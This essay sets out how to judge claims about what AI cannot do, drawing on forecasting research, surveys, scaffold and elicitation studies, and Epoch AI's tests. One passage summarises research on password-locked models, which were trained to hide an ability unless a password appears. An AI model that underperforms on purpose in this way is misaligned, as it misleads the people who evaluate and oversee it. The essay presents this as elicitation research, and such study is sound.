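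Gowers also explained why the claim is hard to pin down. Vinogradov's theorem says that every odd number above some size N is a sum of three primes. Denying it means claiming that, for every N, some larger odd number is not such a sum. Vinogradov showed that this fails for a particular N, so formally he found a counterexample to the denial, but no mathematician would describe the theorem that way. So anyone counting counterexamples has to decide which part of a statement the work is really about.

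In December, *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (djbinder, 2026) compared AI and human results on the 300 open problems that papers mention most often. Counterexamples made up about a fifth of the AI results and about a quarter of the human results of the past decade. Leech and colleagues counted 78 counterexamples (21%) among 372 results in OpenAI's October release.

We need the human figure to judge whether a fifth is a high share of counterexamples for AI's results. If people produce a slightly higher share, AI has no special leaning towards them. The comparison doesn't measure how hard the problems were, and it depends on which problems the companies chose to attempt.

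It also doesn't make the August impression foolish. If a quarter of results are counterexamples, the chance that four out of four would be is only 1 in 256. But people notice a pattern first and then pick the examples that show it, so the real chance is higher than that. Later models may also be better at proofs.

### Why experts don't learn from being wrong

The psychologist James Shanteau found that the reliability of experts' judgement depends more on the nature of the task than on most other things. Armstrong and colleagues applied a table of his to forecasts of when human-level AI will arrive. The last column below applies it to claims about AI's limits.

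| Experts tend to do well when | They tend to do badly when | Claims about what AI cannot do |
|---|---|---|
| The thing they judge stays the same | It changes | New models appear every few months |
| They judge things | They judge behaviour | Partly behaviour, since much depends on what developers try next |
| They agree on what they are looking at | They disagree | Some call o3 a language model and others don't |
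| The problem is fairly predictable | It is less predictable | A new training method can arrive at any time |
| People expect some errors | People expect few errors | "Never" leaves no room for error |
| The task repeats | The task is unique | Each claim concerns a different ability or kind of system |
| They get feedback | They get none | Quick for a named test, absent for "real understanding" |
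| Objective analysis is possible | Only subjective analysis is possible | Possible for plans and proofs, hardly for creativity |
| The problem splits into parts | It does not | It does, but people seldom split it |
| Decision aids are common | They are rare | Rare |

Armstrong and colleagues consider feedback especially important, and people who forecast human-level AI get almost none. They examined a database that Jonathan Wang and Brian Potter of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute had compiled from online sources. It holds 257 predictions about AI from 1950 to 2012, of which 95 give a date. The record is systematic, but the analysis concerns dates, so it doesn't show how often claims about limits fail.

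The predicted dates varied widely, with a standard deviation of 26 years after excluding those beyond 2100. More than a third of the forecasters expected human-level AI 15 to 25 years after they were writing, and the forecasts whose dates had already passed followed the same pattern. Armstrong and colleagues found no evidence that experts' forecasts differed from other people's. Forecasters who say "in twenty years" must wait most of a career to find out whether they were right, and those who say "never" may not find out at all.

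Experts do change their minds when feedback is quick and clear. Quanta Magazine's *The AI Revolution in Math Has Arrived* (2026) reports that mathematicians who had dismissed AI models as too error-prone began to try them after several models solved five of the six problems at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025. The mathematicians could judge the answers themselves, which is rarely possible when the dispute is about whether a model understands.

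Faulty memory also helps these errors persist. Armstrong and colleagues point out that people unconsciously revise their memories and believe they were right all along, so the only safe evidence is what they wrote at the time. Carlini went back to his old talks, but few people in these arguments seem to do the same.

### What surveys of researchers asked

Surveys are less selective than lists of famous quotations, but the answers depend heavily on the question. *Future progress in artificial intelligence* (2025) reports a survey from 2012 and 2013 in which experts could tick any number of approaches that might contribute most to human-level AI. Cognitive science came first with 47.9%. Only 39.6% chose neural networks and 35.5% chose large datasets, the combination behind most of the progress since. The groups of experts differed significantly only on whole brain emulation (copying a brain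 in software), which was chosen by 46% of the researchers from conferences on artificial general intelligence and by none of those from a list of the most-cited AI authors.

The best-known recent survey accompanied a March 2025 report by the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI, 2025). In it, 76% of respondents said that "scaling up" current AI approaches was "unlikely" or "very unlikely" to lead to AGI. The sample was 475 people, 53% of them from North America and 67% from academia, according to The Decoder's *Most AI researchers are skeptical about language models achieving AGI*. Another 19% worked for companies, according to *Teun van der Weij's Shortform*. Most respondents therefore probably had no access to the strongest unreleased models.

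The survey's wording matters more than its sample. Someone who expects AGI within five years, but thinks it will take one more new training method, could honestly answer "very unlikely". *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) describes some doubters who expect targeted improvements to be enough and others who think current systems lack basic capacities such as causal reasoning. The survey's 76% includes all of them. The survey also predates most of the planning, puzzle and mathematics results of 2025 and 2026, so we can't infer from it what the same people would answer now.

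### Late papers, striking headlines and interests

Research on limitations is often out of date when it is published. By the time a team has tested a model, written up the results and waited for reviewers, a better model may be out. Carlini says existing models had already disproved some claims when researchers made them. Literature surveys can date just as fast. In March 2026, *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* reported that models "degrade sharply" on ARC-AGI-2 and ARC-AGI-3. By September, new models had made that judgement obsolete.

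Outsiders also can't test what companies haven't released. On August 28, Schneier and Rafi (2026) wrote in *AI Doesn't Mean the End of Mathematics—at Least Not Yet* that AI models were "nowhere near as capable as experienced academic mathematicians". Less than six weeks later, OpenAI published its 372 results, from a model the public could not use. Gowers was more careful with dates, and opened his August post with a note for readers in the distant future, "a month from now, say", because he expected the models to keep changing.

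Striking results spread further than dull ones, whether they are optimistic or pessimistic about AI. Live Science's *Current AI models a 'dead end' for human-level intelligence, scientists agree* presented the AAAI question about current approaches as one about large language models. Landymore's *Majority of AI Researchers Say Tech Industry Is Pouring Billions* also has "dead end" in its headline. But the researchers had said only that scaling alone was unlikely to reach AGI, and an approach can be very useful without reaching AGI.

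Companies announce what worked. When OpenAI presented solutions to ten hard problems in the summer of 2026, Willison (2026) noted that it did not say how many others it had tried. Results on a list fixed in advance were more modest. Understanding AI reported in early August that models had solved 3 of the 50 open problems in a collection by Epoch AI. In October OpenAI disclosed that its model had attempted about 4,000 problems, which means it made progress on roughly one in eleven. That is a remarkably high rate for open problems, and it is much more informative than the successes alone.

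Interests can push claims in either direction. An AI company raising money gains if investors believe that the remaining faults will soon disappear. It may also gain from calling a fault inherent, because customers can't blame it for a fault that nobody can fix. An academic with a rival design has a reason to call the limits of language models fundamental, and so does LeCun, whose new company pursues a different kind of AI.

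Inside Telecom's *We’re Taking the Wrong Road to Human-Like AI, Experts Say* reports that 79% of researchers in the AAAI survey thought public perception of AI did not match its real abilities, and that 90% thought the mismatch affected research.

An argument can be right even when the person making it has an interest in the conclusion, and throwing out all such arguments would leave very few. Armstrong and colleagues suggest reading a prediction without knowing who wrote it. If the reader already knows, they recommend imagining that it came from the Archbishop of Canterbury, Warren Buffett or the Unabomber, and checking whether it seems more or less convincing.

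## A step-by-step procedure for judging a claimed limitation

Ignoring who made a claim helps a reader judge it fairly, but the reader still has to check whether it is true. The nine steps in this table start with the easiest. Many claims fail one of the first few, which makes the rest unnecessary.

| Step | What goes in | What comes out | Error it prevents |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Write out the claim | The claim as somebody made it | A sentence that names the class of system, the resources, the task and the level | Stretching a result about one system to all of them |
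| 2. Check the test | Questions, answer key, transcripts, and scores of people under the same conditions | The failures that a fair test would still show | Blaming the system for a faulty test |
| 3. Make a serious attempt at elicitation | Better prompts, tools, thinking time, fine-tuning | The best score anyone reached, and what it cost | Taking a poor set-up for a missing ability |
| 4. Vary size, data and training separately | A family of models, or several generations | A trend for each possible cause | Blaming the architecture by default |
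| 5. Look for a proof | Theorems and their assumptions | The systems and inputs that the proof covers | Applying a theorem to the wrong system |
| 6. Look for a cheap change outside the class | Tools, checkers, related designs | The cost and likely date of a way round the limit | Turning a true claim about a component into a bad forecast |
| 7. Consult the record | Similar claims, including those that still stand | A rough starting probability | Reasoning from one famous case |
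| 8. Commit | The results of the other steps | A probability, a date and a result that would change it | Moving the goalposts |
| 9. Score the forecast | What had happened by that date | A number | Remembering that one was right all along |

In step 1, people may be tempted to exaggerate a claim they dislike and to narrow their own. Armstrong and colleagues advise writing down the most reasonable version that evidence could refute, and only then asking whether it is true. Step 5 consists of the six questions about impossibility theorems. Step 7 gives only a rough starting point, since nobody has a fair count of how often such claims fail. A longer wait is more likely when an opponent searches for the worst case or when the task needs near-perfect reliability.

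### Papers that skip the first steps

*Frontier Lag* (Gringras and Salahshoor, 2026) identified 18,574 papers from 2022 to early 2026 that evaluate language models. It estimates that 52.5% of the abstracts drew conclusions about "AI" in general rather than the models tested. Only 18.4% of the full texts gave the date of the test. Of the full texts on reasoning models, 21.2% reported whether reasoning was switched on.

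The typical paper also tested a model well behind the best one available at the time. The gap was about 1.3 times the difference between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4.5. That figure depends partly on estimated test dates, and in the 746 papers that gave a date, the gap was about a third as large. Gringras and Salahshoor didn't repeat any of the tests with better models, so they can't say how many conclusions would change. They propose a 13-item checklist for authors, which would at least let readers carry out step 1 themselves.

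### How much elicitation adds

Ten points gained on a mathematics test are hard to compare with ten points gained on a test of factual knowledge. In *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023) therefore converted such gains into equivalent increases in the computing power used for training. If giving a model a calculator improves it as much as training it with five times the computing power would, the calculator counts as a fivefold increase. Most of the techniques they surveyed were equivalent to more than a fivefold increase, and some to more than a twentyfold one. Fine-tuning usually cost less than 1% as much as the original training.

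The survey draws these results from other papers and includes no new experiments. Researchers seldom publish techniques that don't work, so the average technique probably helps less than these results suggest. The gains were also often limited to one kind of task. Even so, the survey shows why a failure without tools or examples is weak evidence that a model lacks an ability.

*Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models* (2024) tested whether elicitation can recover an ability that a model certainly has. It used models trained to show the ability only when the prompt contained a password. Fine-tuning on a few good demonstrations often recovered the ability without the password, even when the demonstrations covered only part of the subject. When the researchers could judge answers but had no demonstrations, rewarding good answers often worked too, though less reliably.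 Natural failures may be different, since nobody hid those abilities on purpose. But failure after this kind of fine-tuning is much better evidence of a limit than failure after a few prompts.

The scaffold can greatly affect a model's score. *From Question Answering to Task Completion* (2026) reports that Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored from 33.6% to 53.6% on a set of programming tasks, depending on the scaffold. The later Claude Opus 4.5 scored 76.8% in a scaffold of about 100 lines of code and 77.6% in a far more elaborate one. A controlled comparison found that better models do not need less help, although these scores might suggest that they do.

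*Scaffold Effects on GAIA* (Starace, 2026) tested five models in three scaffolds on questions that require web searches and reading files. On the harder questions, Claude Opus 4.7's accuracy differed by 28 percentage points between scaffolds when runs spoiled by a software fault were excluded, and by 14 points when those runs were counted as wrong. The simplest scaffold also had a different set of tools, which may explain part of the gap. Among the three Anthropic models tested, the strongest gained the most from a structured scaffold on the harder questions, although Starace had predicted that stronger models would depend less on the scaffold.

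Public leaderboards rarely separate the model's influence from the scaffold's, because most models appear in only one scaffold. Bulut (2026, *Model or Scaffold?*) found 35 runs on a programming test where models and scaffolds overlapped enough to compare them. The model accounted for 81% of the differences in ability, the scaffold for 14%, and the combination of the two for 5%. With so few runs, the scaffold's share could be anywhere from 2% to 39%. Combinations can still matter in single cases. For example, one company's scaffold produced Claude 3.5 Sonnet's best result and one of GPT-4o's worst.

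*SWE-Bench Pro V2* (2026) tested three open models in three scaffolds. The model explained 2.7% of the variation in whether an attempt succeeded and the scaffold explained 0.3%, a ratio of about nine to one, which is roughly in line with Bulut's result. Both shares are small because most of the variation came from the tasks and from causes that neither the model nor the scaffold accounts for. The scaffold mainly affected token use, and one model used twice as many tokens per solved task in one scaffold as in another.

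For step 3, this suggests trying two or three good scaffolds and a little fine-tuning. If the model still fails, a fourth scaffold is unlikely to help much, and the failure starts to count as evidence for the claimed limitation.

### Committing to a forecast and scoring it

The evidence for steps 7 to 9 comes mostly from forecasting in other fields. Armstrong and colleagues cite evidence that comparing a case with similar past cases improves accuracy, at least in some areas. In 1994 Donald MacGregor and J. Scott Armstrong (not the Armstrong of the 2014 AI study) found that splitting a question into parts helped people estimate very large and uncertain quantities but often made other estimates worse. So although splitting a claim into class, resources, task and level makes it clearer, multiplying a long chain of guessed probabilities may not improve the forecast.

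Practice and scoring seem to help forecasters. In an American forecasting tournament that began in 2011, less than an hour of training made predictions about world events roughly 6–11% more accurate. A common way to score a forecast is to square the difference between the probability and the outcome (1 if the event happened, 0 if not), so lower scores are better. Someone who gave a 90% chance that a limit would last until 2028 scores 0.01 if it does and 0.81 if it doesn't. Answering 50% every time scores 0.25.

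Someone other than the predictor should do the scoring. When volunteers checked the predictions in a 1999 book by the futurist Ray Kurzweil, Armstrong and colleagues found them surprisingly good, but Kurzweil's assessment of his own record was very inaccurate.

People on both sides can name in advance what would change their minds. Carlini asked sceptics to do so, and said he would be much more sceptical of very rapid progress himself if nobody showed within a year or two how to train new models on the output of current ones. On the other side, Bakshi (2026) argues in *What General Intelligence Requires* that neither scaling alone nor any single new architecture can produce general intelligence. The claim is very broad, but Bakshi attaches five predictions to it, each with a type of test and a result that would refute it.

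### How much should repeated failures count?

Suppose someone thinks there is a 30% chance that a limitation is inherent. If it is fixable, they think each new generation of models has an even chance of overcoming it. The next generation then fails to overcome it.

An inherent limit was certain to survive the attempt to fix it, so it contributes the full 30%. A fixable limit had a 50% chance of surviving, so it contributes 70% × 0.5 = 35%. The probability that the limit is inherent is now 30/(30 + 35), or 46%. After three failed attempts, the fixable part falls to 70% × 0.5^3 = 8.75%, and the probability that the limit is inherent rises to 30/38.75, or 77%.

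Suppose the prior probability that a limitation is inherent is 0.3, and a fixable limitation has probability r of being overcome in any one generation. After n generations have failed to overcome it, the probability that it is inherent is 0.3/(0.3 + 0.7(1 − r)^n). The result depends heavily on r.

| Chance that a fixable limit falls per generation | After one failure | After three failures |
|---|---|---|
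| 10% | 32% | 37% |
| 50% | 46% | 77% |
| 80% | 68% | 98% |

Two people can therefore start from the same 30%, see the same three failures, and end up at 37% and 98%. They should argue about how quickly a fixable limitation would have been overcome, which they may never have discussed.

The calculation also assumes that somebody made a serious attempt in each generation. If nobody did, the failures are not evidence and the probability stays at 30%. If there was only a one-in-five chance of a serious attempt in each generation, r drops from 50% to 10%, and three failures raise the probability only to 37%.

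People often don't know r, the chance that an attempt succeeds if the limitation is fixable. Someone might start with a 30% probability that the limitation is inherent, and think that if it is fixable, r is equally likely to be 50% or 10%. After three failed attempts, the probability that it is inherent rises to about 50%. The probability that it is fixable with an r of 10% also rises, from 35% to about 43%, while the probability that it is fixable with an r of 50% falls from 35% to about 7%. So repeated failure is evidence that a limitation is inherent, but also evidence that it is fixable but slow to fix.

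### Can language models keep learning after training?

A language model's weights normally stay the same once a company releases it. Telling a chatbot it did a good job doesn't change them, as Transformer's *Teaching AI to learn* explains. Constant updates are risky because training on new material can damage what a network learned before, a problem called catastrophic forgetting. The human brain stores new memories quickly in one region, the hippocampus, while another, the neocortex, changes slowly. Transformer reports that many researchers see the lack of anything similar in language models as a big roadblock to general AI, perhaps the biggest. *Unsolved research problems on the road to AGI* goes further, saying language models have made no progress on continual learning.

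Writing out the claim shows that it has several versions. "A model with fixed weights does not change its weights" is true by definition, so it doesn't help predict what the model can do. A more useful version is that no system built on such a model can improve as much over three months in a job as a new employee does, whatever notes the system keeps. A stronger version is that no such system can do this even if developers update the weights.

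A fair test (step 2) would give people and the system the same job for three months and let both keep notes. Testers could also run a second copy of the system and delete its notes every morning. The difference in performance between the two copies would measure what the system had learned, separately from how good it was on the first day. ARC-AGI-3 measures learning within a game, which is much shorter than three months.

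For step 3, the obvious remedy is better notes. *When Memories Get Good* imagines a model that can read a million tokens at once. Each task uses half of that and produces 1,000 tokens of notes. At ten tasks a day, the notes fill the other half in 50 days. By then the company may have released a better model, which can use the same notes. On this account, the remedy requires no theoretical breakthrough, although it makes the model better informed between releases, not more intelligent.

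*Are We in a Continual Learning Overhang?* gives reasons for doubt. Finding the right item among millions of tokens is difficult. A model that reads notes also probably recombines ideas it already has, while changing its weights might let it form new ones. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel also gives reasons to expect slower progress for a while, though the reply in *Dwarkesh Patel on Continual Learning* is less sceptical about many of them.

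Changing one thing at a time has given some evidence. Better memory settings tripled GPT-5.6's score on ARC-AGI-3, so part of its failure to learn had come from the set-up. That result is weak evidence about learning over months. There is also no proof that fixed weights prevent learning. A transformer with unlimited room to write can run a learning algorithm, though a real model has limited room and may never have learned to do this.

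Developers can also move outside the class of systems the limit applies to by fine-tuning a model on a customer's work. They already know how to do this, though each customer needs a separate copy and the fine-tuning has to be repeated for each new model. Past cases suggest that this sort of addition can work, since o1 and the ARC-AGI-3 scaffolds supplied abilities that the bare models lacked. But an agent that learns from everything it reads can also learn what an attacker has written, so this limit shares one feature with limits that last.

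On this evidence, the chance that the limit is inherent is probably about 20% for fixed weights with notes, and 5% if developers may update the weights. The chance of a system passing the three-month test by the end of 2028 is perhaps 45% with fixed weights and 55% with updates. These numbers are judgements, and they aren't very reliable because there have been few serious tests. If two generations of models took the test and the copy with notes did no better than the copy without, the 20% would rise to 50%, again assuming that a fixable limit has an even chance of being overcome in each generation.

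### Do language models need far more data than people?

Continual learning and data efficiency are separate matters, because a system could keep learning for years and still need thousands of examples of everything. The sceptical case on data efficiency starts with the fact that a child hears perhaps 100 million words by age 13, while Meta trained Llama 3.1 on about 15 trillion tokens, more than 100,000 times as many. *The data black hole at the center of AI*, from Patel's podcast, says it isn't clear that training has become much more efficient in recent years. In this view, models have improved mainly because developers gave them more and better data.

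But the comparison is unequal, because the child also sees and touches things and has a brain shaped by evolution, while the model learns far more law, medicine and foreign languages than any child. Knoche makes a related point in an online exchange about self-driving cars. People have about two decades of other experience before their first driving lesson, so thirty hours of lessons are only part of how they learn to drive. A fair comparison for those lessons is teaching something new to a model that has already been trained.

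So anyone making the claim has to specify which kind of learning they mean. The claim is already false in at least one area of learning unfamiliar tasks after training, because GPT-6 Astra usually learned ARC-AGI-3's games in fewer actions than people needed. In OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, Greg Kamradt of ARC Prize says the model had become both better at solving unfamiliar environments and more efficient at learning how to solve them. Success at such games doesn't show that a model could learn a physical skill or a profession as quickly as a person.

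For training from scratch, the claim is much stronger. The best way to test it is to keep the amount of data fixed and change the method. The BabyLM Challenge, a contest that began in 2023, does this by limiting teams to 100 million words. In the first round, the best entries beat some models trained on trillions of words on some of the contest's tests. It is therefore too strong to say there has been no progress, but in general these small models were still far less capable than a 13-year-old.

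No known theorem proves that a transformer must need 100,000 times as much text as a child. The limit on arbitrary facts such as birthdays applies to people too. The brain can learn from little data, so needing a lot of data can't be an inherent limit of every possible machine, though it could still be one for transformers.

In many fields, developers can get round the problem by producing more data (step 6). Davidson and colleagues describe a model that wrote programming puzzles and solutions, which software then checked. Fine-tuning on the correct ones took about 0.04% of the computing power used in the original training. This works when a computer can check the answers, but it helps much less with a rare disease or a decision that a company makes once in ten years.

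It seems reasonable to give a 40% chance that no transformer trained from random weights on only 100 million words of text can ever match a 13-year-old on a newly written reading test. The chance that one will do so by the end of 2028 is perhaps 15%. The 40% should go up if scores in contests like BabyLM stop rising for several rounds even though teams keep trying new architectures and training methods.

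We can't infer much about jobs from either number. To judge whether AI will do a certain kind of work, it helps to ask how much data exists for that work and whether a computer can check the results.

### Epoch AI's attempt to automate its own work

Epoch AI has tested models on its own work, with the tasks and the level of performance clearly stated. In October 2026, its staff gave six models 11 tasks, from designing graphics to drafting short research articles (Mantell and Stewart 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). They graded the results by the standards they apply to employees, where 100% means that Epoch could leave the task to the model. The best two models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, averaged 65%.

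Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) warn in *We tried to automate Epoch* that meeting 65% of the requirements doesn't put the models 65% of the way to automating the work, since they may have met the easier requirements first. Every piece of work the models produced would have gone back for revision. In one task, GPT-6 Astra had to run a pilot experiment on other models and gave them too few tokens, so 22% of the runs returned no answer. It then presented these failures as a key finding about what the models could do, a mistake people have also made when testing AI.

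In November, Hong reported on six newer models, and again none met the employee standard on any task. GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65% and Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 82%. Two Claude models reached contractor level at analysing a data centre, so whether they "can do" that task depends on whether the claim is about contractor or employee level. On research tasks, the models tended to reuse existing ideas and settle for their first attempt.

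This is good evidence that the best models of November 2026 could not replace Epoch's staff on these tasks, but very weak evidence of an inherent limit. The best score rose from 65% to 82% in about a month, though the two rounds may not be strictly comparable. In October, Epoch also dropped the task of making a basic chart because Fable 5.1 usually did it acceptably on the first try. That is sensible for a test of what remains difficult, but it hides progress, because a test that drops each task once models master it will always show models failing.

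There is probably less than a 5% chance that the remaining failures are inherent to agents built on language models. A more useful forecast is that there is about an 85% chance a model will meet the employee standard on at least one of the November tasks by the end of 2027. Epoch's graders could score that forecast, preferably without knowing which work came from a model.

### Objections to the procedure

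Some of these steps take a lot of time or money. Few people can train a family of models, and elicitation is slow. According to Starace, METR spent two to three weeks of an engineer's work on the scaffolds for two models. But writing out a claim takes minutes, and a reader can often check a test in an afternoon. Fine-tuning is also cheaper than it sounds. Davidson and colleagues put the computing cost of training GPT-4 at around $50 million, and some kinds of fine-tuning cost 0.01% of that, or about $5,000. The effort should depend on what is at stake. All nine steps are worth following for a claim that models can never help with a dangerous weapon, but not for a joke about their spelling.

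Another objection is that nobody can try methods that don't exist yet. This is true, so failures alone can never take the probability to 100%. It also affects the choice of r, since a limitation that needs a new training method to overcome may persist for many generations and then disappear suddenly, as the one in planning did when o1-preview came out.

The hardest objection is that a limit inherent to language models may still disappear from AI within a few years, because someone may invent a class of system that nobody has thought of yet. Astral Codex Ten's *New Paradigms Won't Save You* estimates how soon this could happen using Lindy's law, a rule of thumb that assumes something that has lasted *a* years has a *t*/(*a* + *t*) chance of ending within the next *t* years. The transformer is nine years old, so the chance of an equally important advance within three years is 3/(9 + 3), or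 25%. For an advance as important as deep learning, which the post dates to 2010, the chance reaches 25% in a little over five years.

The rule uses only the age of the last advance, so the answer depends on which advance one picks. The chance of a new class reaches 25% in eight months if one picks chain of thought, which the post dates to 2024, but takes more than 20 years to reach 25% if one picks neural networks, which date from the 1950s. The estimate is crude, but leaving new classes out is worse because it amounts to giving them a probability of zero.

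Including new classes of system can change a forecast a good deal. Suppose three failed generations have raised the probability of an inherent limit to 77%, and three more generations will arrive in the next three years. If the limit is fixable, they have an 87.5% chance of overcoming it, which contributes 23% × 0.875, or about 20%, to the forecast. If the limit is inherent, but there is a 25% chance that a new class of system will lack it, that adds 77% × 0.25, or about 19%. The chance that some AI system will do the task within three years is therefore 39%, even though the limit is probably inherent to the systems people use now.
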